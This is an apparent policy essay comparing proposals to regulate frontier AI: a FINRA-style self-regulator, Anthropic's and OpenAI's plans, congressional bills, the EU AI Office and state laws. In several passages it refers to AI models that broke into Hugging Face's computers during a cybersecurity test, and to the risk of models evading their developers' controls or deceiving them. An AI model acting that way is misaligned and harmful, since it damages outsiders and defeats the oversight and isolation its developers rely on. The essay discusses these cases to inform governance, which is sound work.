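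Thomas would fund the self-regulatory organization through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 300 of them would cost $300 million a year before the organization bought any computing time. A 0.1% charge on $300 billion of computing spending would cover their pay. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates.

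Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO to sign off on tests. The license would make them personally accountable. Because they could take it to another employer, they might also find it easier to refuse a boss who wanted a quick signature.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Cloud companies and deployers could not offer a foreign closed model in the United States until the SRO had certified it. For models with public weights, the supervisor would keep a registry of cleared versions, and a deployer would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get a forbidden model, but he expects the rules to work better on businesses, which account for most use.

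The president could start a smaller version of this arrangement without Congress. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets companies make voluntary agreements with protection from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the agreed standards.

Congress could instead give an ordinary agency industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. Thomas replies that Congress has never done this but has repeatedly given these advantages to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). That is a fair point about what Congress tends to do, though an agency with the same advantages might work equally well.

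### Who pays the examiner

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer but worry about industry money. They cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid the agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't like one agency's opinion could take its business to another, so a strict agency risked losing customers. Many top-rated bonds turned out to be very bad investments.

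An SRO with compulsory membership doesn't have quite this problem, because a developer can't take its model to a more generous SRO. Under Thomas's plan, a developer also couldn't cut off the money, because the statute would require the charge. Some of the companies that would pay it, including Google, are also frontier developers, but that probably matters less than whether they can withhold payment.

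The comparison applies much better to audits. If a developer may choose and pay its own auditor, a strict auditor can lose the next contract. That could happen under the September accord.

Developers could influence an SRO through its staff even without controlling its budget. Thomas would have member companies lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. This would keep the rules technically up to date, but some of the people writing them would expect to return to a developer afterwards. Concerns about conflicts of interest have plagued FINRA despite its public majority, according to Kahn (2026), in *Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI gains momentum*. Nguyen and colleagues mention "composition drift", in which the public governors' outside interests change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

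Their remedy is to divide the work by who pays for it. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Institutions with a record of public service would do the testing. For instance, RAND could contribute expertise in security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute expertise in civil rights. Developers would have to commit money together with access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

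This would probably protect the standards better than Thomas's board, but the outside money would be hard to find. If it came from Congress, the standard-setters would depend on the yearly appropriations that Thomas wants to avoid, and a foundation can lose interest. A compulsory charge on computing looks like a decent compromise, since the money comes from the industry but the charge works like a tax.

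In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Graham Steele (2026) draws a stricter lesson from finance. He allows SROs a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. Thomas might not object much, since he gives the supervisor many powers. Steele's argument applies more strongly to the private authority that the companies planned in September.

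### A club of six

FINRA has thousands of members, so a single brokerage has little influence over it, whereas the September accord had only six corporate signatories. In his October article, Nguyen argued that FINRA's legitimacy comes partly from its size and its independent board. He proposed that an AI body admit other kinds of members, such as banks and health-care companies that deploy frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on standards, and if the SRO ignored them, they could complain publicly or go to a government overseer.

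Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Thomas's plan would not satisfy him, because if Cohere trained a model above the threshold, it would have to obey the SRO's rules in the American market without a vote on them. Thomas points out that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they did not write, and that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.

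Governments may be harder to satisfy than companies. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that tested for hacking and bioweapons but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect the funding for tests of privacy and other rights. Covering jobs and inequality would make the body more popular, but it would also give safety engineers a say in economic policy, where they have no particular qualifications.

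A body with early access to every developer's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues want rules about secrecy in place before the first such finding, warning that secrecy otherwise tends to expand. The rules would keep public ratings, confidential reports to developers and classified details separate.

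### How the SEC took over

An essay from the Cato Institute objects that self-regulation may not stay self-regulation for long. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded and cleaned, but hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the association that later became FINRA.

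The exchanges and the association did not always do the job well enough. In 1975 Congress made more of their rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. The SEC also pressured them informally. FINRA still does much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decides how that work is done. The essay concedes that some of this was justified, since a body that can close a business needs supervision.

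Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency could approve every rule, replace inadequate ones and enforce the law alongside the self-regulatory organization (SRO) from the start. The securities industry took four decades to reach roughly this arrangement, and the plan would avoid the long period in which brokers had too little supervision. But requiring approval for every rule weakens the argument that an SRO can act quickly. If the agency takes six months to approve a new hacking test, writing the test in a week saves little time.

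The Cato essay proposes several smaller bodies instead, each attached to an agency with expertise in the subject. One for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum standard of testing. The private bodies would research, test and audit, but an agency would either make any decision to punish a company or stop a release, or promptly review it before it took effect.

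Separating testing from the power to act on the results seems sensible, but the essay also proposes that evaluators compete. Competition could produce better tests, or it could let developers look for the most lenient evaluator, as banks did with the rating agencies. The essay acknowledges this danger and relies on the federal minimum, cross-audits and published performance measures to contain it. A general-purpose model would also have to satisfy several bodies, and a danger that none of them was responsible for, such as a model that deceives its developer, might get less attention.

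### Constitutional limits

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let private parties help exercise coercive government power only if public officials supervise them and keep the final authority. FINRA's rules bind people who never agreed to them, so courts have looked closely at how much control the SEC has over FINRA.

In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An appeals court found a similar problem in 2022, holding that the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the rules of the horseracing authority that Congress created in 2020. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the commission change those rules.

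Thomas's plan accounts for this by having the supervisor approve all rules and impose the heaviest penalties. But a developer still could not deploy a model that failed the SRO's tests, and if it had no other product as important, a failed test might hurt it nearly as much as expulsion hurts a broker. A court could well want the agency to review that decision first. If the developer could sell the model during the appeal, the test would protect nobody for months, but a ban on sales might make the developer lose a whole generation of models because of a mistaken test. The Cato essay suggests that Congress set deadlines for the review and decide in advance whether a model may go on sale with temporary safeguards.

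*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) raises an objection that more supervision would not answer. Zac Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which argued in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His argument rests on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, but lets Congress allow a simpler appointment for junior ones. In Morgan's view, FINRA's staff exercise executive power when they examine firms, enforce securities law and write regulations, yet none of them were appointed as the clause requires.

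FINRA and its predecessor have policed brokers since 1939, and a court might hesitate to upset an arrangement that old. It might also decide that people who work for a private body are not federal officers, provided that the SEC has the final say. A new AI body would not have FINRA's long history to protect it.

Thomas wants governors whom the president can neither appoint nor remove, to protect safety rules from changes of administration, but Morgan thinks that people with such power must answer to the president. A compromise would let the private body set standards and run tests, and leave every binding decision to a properly appointed official, but the president could then fire the person with the power to stop a release.

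## A government regulator should have the final word

Writing good rules doesn't give a private body the right to decide how much danger other people should live with. When a developer releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the people who could die include many who never used the product or agreed to the risk. Unlike customers, these people can't leave a company they distrust, but they can at least vote out the politicians who appoint a regulator.

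Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." He thinks the choice is between rules written by those who control AI and rules written by democratic institutions.

A developer's better technical knowledge doesn't settle who should have the final word, because a developer can understand a risk perfectly well and still have less to lose from it than the public does. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could release a model now or spend three more months making it safer, and everyone agrees that releasing it now carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $20 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is about $1 billion. If an early release would earn it an extra $5 billion, its shareholders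 gain by going ahead. A regulator would have to count everyone's gains and losses, including what customers lose by waiting.

Current law mostly leaves this decision to the developer. The state laws require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no law requires the safety practices themselves to be adequate. A developer could therefore comply by writing a weak plan and following it. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory.

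The September accord does not meet these demands. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more hopeful but says the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### The license nobody has published

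The federal government already has more say over AI model releases than its voluntary rules suggest. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote in July that the White House had begun "de facto requiring" safety tests before companies widely released their most advanced models. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders still could not tell which models the unpublished framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

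In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way uses the same episode to argue for a proper statute. Third Way notes that when the administration lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic, it did not explain why or say what had changed to make the model safe. Third Way also asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Pentagon.

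This is an argument for giving the government a clearer power and for limiting it. Developers now have to guess what the White House will object to. Under a good statute, a developer could read the test in advance, see that its rivals faced the same one, and appeal if it failed.

### Anthropic's framework

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, one of the most detailed proposals for a regulator from a company that would have to obey it. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Thomas's plan, so it is probably the financial conditions that would exclude most smaller companies.

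Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk from their models. Each year they would certify that they had followed their own safety frameworks. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

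Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with any key claims. It would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential but could criticize the developer freely.

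Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Ideally, it says, a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself, and might eventually replace the private evaluators.

Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a release. It offers a set of options, in which an agency would look for any of four violations:

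- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, bar the developer from releasing further covered models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. Developers would also face civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. These penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic gives no figures. The framework does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

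Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One would make it go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. This second restraint is a major concession because it could give the final word on a model's danger to a private evaluator, possibly one the developer had chosen. If the evaluator cleared a model that the agency's scientists considered dangerous, the agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed, but not that it was wrong.

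### The leaked bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only after showing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

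The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order rather than issue it itself, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing the order.

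An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represented the proposals in the June framework. That is partly true, since court enforcement was one of the framework's options. But Anthropic had also suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning them at random, while the bill would let evaluators certify themselves. The bill would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

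Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government, and the export controls in June did give it reason to worry. But the draft relies heavily on a judge with no technical staff, who would have to work out from scratch whether a model might kill more than 50 people, and decide quickly enough for the answer to matter.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law eight days before Anthropic's framework. Its main proposal was a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, according to a provision-by-provision analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. If five developers finished models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to test only two, the other three could be released without a completed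 evaluation.

The Institute for Security and Technology found other gaps in the blueprint, which attached several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it was measuring. OpenAI also assumed that a new industry of private assessors would emerge, but with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent.

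A check that cannot stop a release still seems able to influence a company, though some people would say it is not a check at all. The blueprint would also tie government purchases to the requirements and would not give developers blanket protection from liability for severe harm. A company that ignored a bad result from CAISI could therefore lose federal customers, and an injured person could use the result in court to show that the company knew of the danger. These are decent reasons for a company to listen, but they are much weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, which is when people most want a veto.

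Sam Altman has also proposed an international forum. Unless governments gave it legal powers, a national regulator would still have to issue any order to hold back a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by the first week of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

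| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Control over release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

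The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. The difference between a license and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow. Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until the agency approves it, so a staff shortage delays good models along with bad ones. If the agency only has the power to block, a model it hasn't examined may go on sale. A license is safer, and it would also give companies a strong reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget, which is perhaps an underrated advantage.

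Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a regulator could block a dangerous model, but without a binding standard, a developer might not know beforehand what counted as "dangerous". The SAFE AI Act would let the government write that standard, which would answer the complaint that no law requires safety practices to be adequate.

The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in other ways. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably have made it easier for Hugging Face to recover its losses from OpenAI. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs it uses to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers go much further than checking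 finished products, because limiting how fast a whole industry can advance affects national security and the economy as well as safety.

The draft's main problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, and by then developers would probably have replaced today's models several times. In the meantime, the Secretary would have to decide what counted as an emergency without the evaluators and standards that are supposed to inform such decisions.

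The sponsors describe the bill differently. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Sara Jacobs said in her congressional office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, spoke more mildly of clear rules and outside review. The difference may matter because, even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, a bill will need either the signature of a president who has promised not to slow AI down or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

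The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with emergencies. It would make developers of certain powerful AI systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. This might work well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but it would do little about a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

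### Models that never leave the company

A regulator that reviews models only when they are released could miss some of the most dangerous ones. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, calls this an enormous blind spot. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was already public, but OpenAI had not yet released the other, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it.

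Toner thinks regulators should stop treating AI companies as ordinary software vendors. Laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, chemical plants and banks all face oversight of their internal operations, because an accident there can hurt people outside. AI developers now use their most advanced models to build the next ones, so the models they keep to themselves may matter as much as those they sell.

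Her first step would be simple. The government could take the tests it already wants before a release and run them regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models in use inside each company. Later it could borrow from other industries:

- Resident examiners, like the teams of regulators who work inside major banks.
- Levels of required protection that rise with the danger, as in biological research.
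- Incident reports, so that other companies and the government learn what went wrong.

New models can arrive within weeks of each other, so a company could train a model, use it heavily and replace it between two quarterly tests. Testing can also be dangerous, since the July break-in happened during a cybersecurity test. More frequent testing would therefore need better isolation, and a resident examiner might be more useful for checking the isolation than for running the tests.

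Reporting requirements also have a gap. Toner says no current policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the public or the government about the break-in. The Institute for Law & AI is more cautious, finding it far from clear whether the incident triggered the reporting laws. Anthropic's proposed definition covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures somebody, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. It might not cover a model that broke into another company's computers without doing any of these things.

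Several newer proposals would apply to AI companies' internal work. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a developer uses a model internally. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says legislation will be needed to make every company accept them.

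Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson of the July break-in was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was leading regulators toward the wrong fixes. She could be right about the hype without undermining Toner's proposal. If the break-in was an ordinary failure to isolate a test, an on-site examiner could have checked the isolation. Toner's case rests on the fact that a company's internal activity harmed outsiders.

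### The European AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator with some of these powers, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Anthropic chose the same threshold but combined it with conditions on revenue and spending. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

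These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

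Developers can release models without the AI Office's approval. They assess their own compliance, often by following a code of practice, and the Office can step in afterwards. The timing is similar in Anthropic's framework, but the Commission can act on its own evaluation of a model without first persuading a court. The developer can then challenge the Commission's decision in court.

By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how it would use them against a large American developer. The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a developer kept inside its own offices in California. The US government is better placed to regulate such models.

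### Does certification protect the big companies?

A common objection is that certification would favor large companies. Suppose it cost $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its revenue. The large company might even support the requirement because it kept the start-up out of the market.

Anthropic's thresholds largely avoid this problem, since the start-up would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. A company that had just reached $500 million in AI revenue would pay 4% of it, which is unpleasant but probably bearable. But a developer that earned $400 million and spent $900 million a year on research and development would escape every duty in the framework, even if its model were as good at designing pathogens as any of Google's. Anthropic says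 that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. That would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more small companies.

Certification is also unlikely to be the main barrier to new competitors. Wheeler warned at a Brookings event in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A newcomer that can't get enough chips faces a bigger obstacle than certification.

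Delay is probably a more serious worry than fees. During a two-month review, an established developer can keep selling its older models, but a challenger with one product may have nothing to sell. A deadline would help, although automatic release at the deadline would repeat the flaw in OpenAI's blueprint. The regulator could instead allow release to a few customers while it finishes the review.

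Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that government should oversee safety standards more than dictate practices. Requiring every developer to have a 50-person safety department would favor Google, whereas a smaller company could find a cheaper way to meet a rule that a model must not give useful help to someone making a pathogen. Some small companies might even volunteer for certification, since a bank that would never rely on an unknown start-up's own tests might rely on the government's.

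## Legislatures should set minimum protections for the public

Certifying frontier models would do little to protect a teenager who comes to depend on a companion chatbot, or someone who gets bad advice from a paid AI legal service. Products like these often come from companies far below Anthropic's proposed thresholds, and the models behind them might pass every test for hacking and bioweapons. Some people therefore want legislatures to set minimum protections for the public, whoever supervises frontier models. They usually want companies to make honest claims, design products with reasonable care, take extra precautions with children and report serious incidents. They also want injured people to be able to sue.

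A legislature can provide baseline consumer protection by imposing duties on a whole industry at once, whatever each company promises or writes into its contracts. It matters that contracts can't remove these duties, because hardly anyone reads a chatbot's terms of service, which typically limit what the company owes a user if something goes wrong. Users also can't negotiate those terms, and bystanders never see them.

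### Beier and MacCarthy's proposal

David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, and Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would treat catastrophic and everyday harms differently. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), they propose a federal license for every frontier model. An approved independent auditor would first examine the model against standards from a neutral technical agency such as NIST. At least initially, the standards would cover only hacking, biological dangers and loss of control. Serious violations could bring criminal as well as civil penalties.

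After a developer submitted its audit, approval would become automatic after a set time, as in merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the government has asked for more information or gone to court. This resembles the automatic release in OpenAI's blueprint but seems less risky, because someone outside the company would have finished an audit before the waiting period began.

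For everyday harms, Beier and MacCarthy would leave in place state consumer protection law, privacy law and tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as negligence. Beier had argued in January, in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, that suits for fraud or negligence provide a remedy without imposing conflicting technical standards. He is mostly right, since two states with different testing rules might force a developer to test everything twice, whereas a duty not to defraud people is much the same in Ohio as in Texas. But a verdict that a design was negligent does put pressure on developers to change it, and different juries can reach different verdicts.

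The proposal would cover whoever provides a model to the public, without separating developers from deployers, because companies like Google are both. This stops developers and deployers from blaming each other, but it might miss a model that a developer uses only internally, and part of July's break-in happened through such use.

The other problem is how to divide authority between federal and state law. Beier and MacCarthy want federal law alone to govern biological weapons and cybersecurity risks, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is a cybersecurity risk that may also give the victim a negligence claim under state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state suits claiming that the device was unsafe. A developer with a federal license would surely argue that its license blocks state suits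 too. Congress could prevent this by stating in the statute that a license is no defense to an ordinary lawsuit.

### What consumer law already does

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The ban covers AI without mentioning it. In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

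State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, often with stronger penalties. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation, so a company that makes a false claim to a million people could owe a very large sum. Many terms of service require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration, but attorneys general can still sue in court because they never agreed to those terms.

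These officials can also investigate without a new AI statute. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

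AI companies probably also lack a legal protection that helped social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what its users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that this protection is generally acknowledged not to cover what a company's own model produces. They want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products.

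Existing consumer law has large gaps, though. The law on deception can be harder on a company that publishes detailed safety assurances than on one that says little, because the second company has made fewer promises it could break. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Neither kind of law generally requires a company to test a model, plan for emergencies or tell the government about an accident. Bystanders also get less help than customers, because they didn't buy anything from the company.

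Schonander and MacCarthy would fill some of these gaps with two federal laws. One would deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The other, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, sponsored by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, would make businesses assess how their AI affects consumers and try to reduce any harm. The FTC would enforce it. This act would come closer to a federal minimum standard than the frontier law because it would apply to ordinary businesses that deploy AI.

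### Four state laws

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, while California's SB 243 deals with companion chatbots.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | From when | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
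| SB 243 (California) | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to Californians | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; have a suicide-prevention protocol; protect known minors | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
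| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus whistleblower protections and a yearly independent audit | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three frontier laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits largely unsupervised, or the model evading control.

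The duty to report is narrower than it sounds. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is much like the one Anthropic proposed. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control both count only if someone gets hurt. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and did $50 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it.

California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited certain categories of incident to those that caused harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. For the biggest developers, the penalty may therefore matter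 less than the embarrassment of being sued.

The penalties also apply only to large developers. Under SB 53, a company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, yet it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. The other two laws have the same gap.

In New York's version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an office inside the Department of Financial Services will keep a register of large frontier developers, charge them for its costs and write further rules. A developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in New York without registering, but the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid charges. The office's power to write rules seems more valuable than the registration requirement. California's technology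 department can only recommend changes to its law's main definitions, and the legislature then has to act on them.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have relevant expertise and see unredacted documents, and it bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result and must publish a redacted report. But the developer picks the auditor, whose main job is to check that the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

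Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties under any of these three laws. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group could not sue OpenAI under SB 53.

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has no revenue threshold, so it covers a two-person start-up as well as a large company. If users could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person, the company must tell them that it isn't one. The company must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every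 three hours to take a break.

The word "knows" leaves a gap, because a company that never learns a user's age may avoid the duties toward minors. It can also be hard to tell which products are covered. Customer service bots are exempt, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty over general-purpose chatbots. A student might use the same chatbot for both algebra help and companionship.

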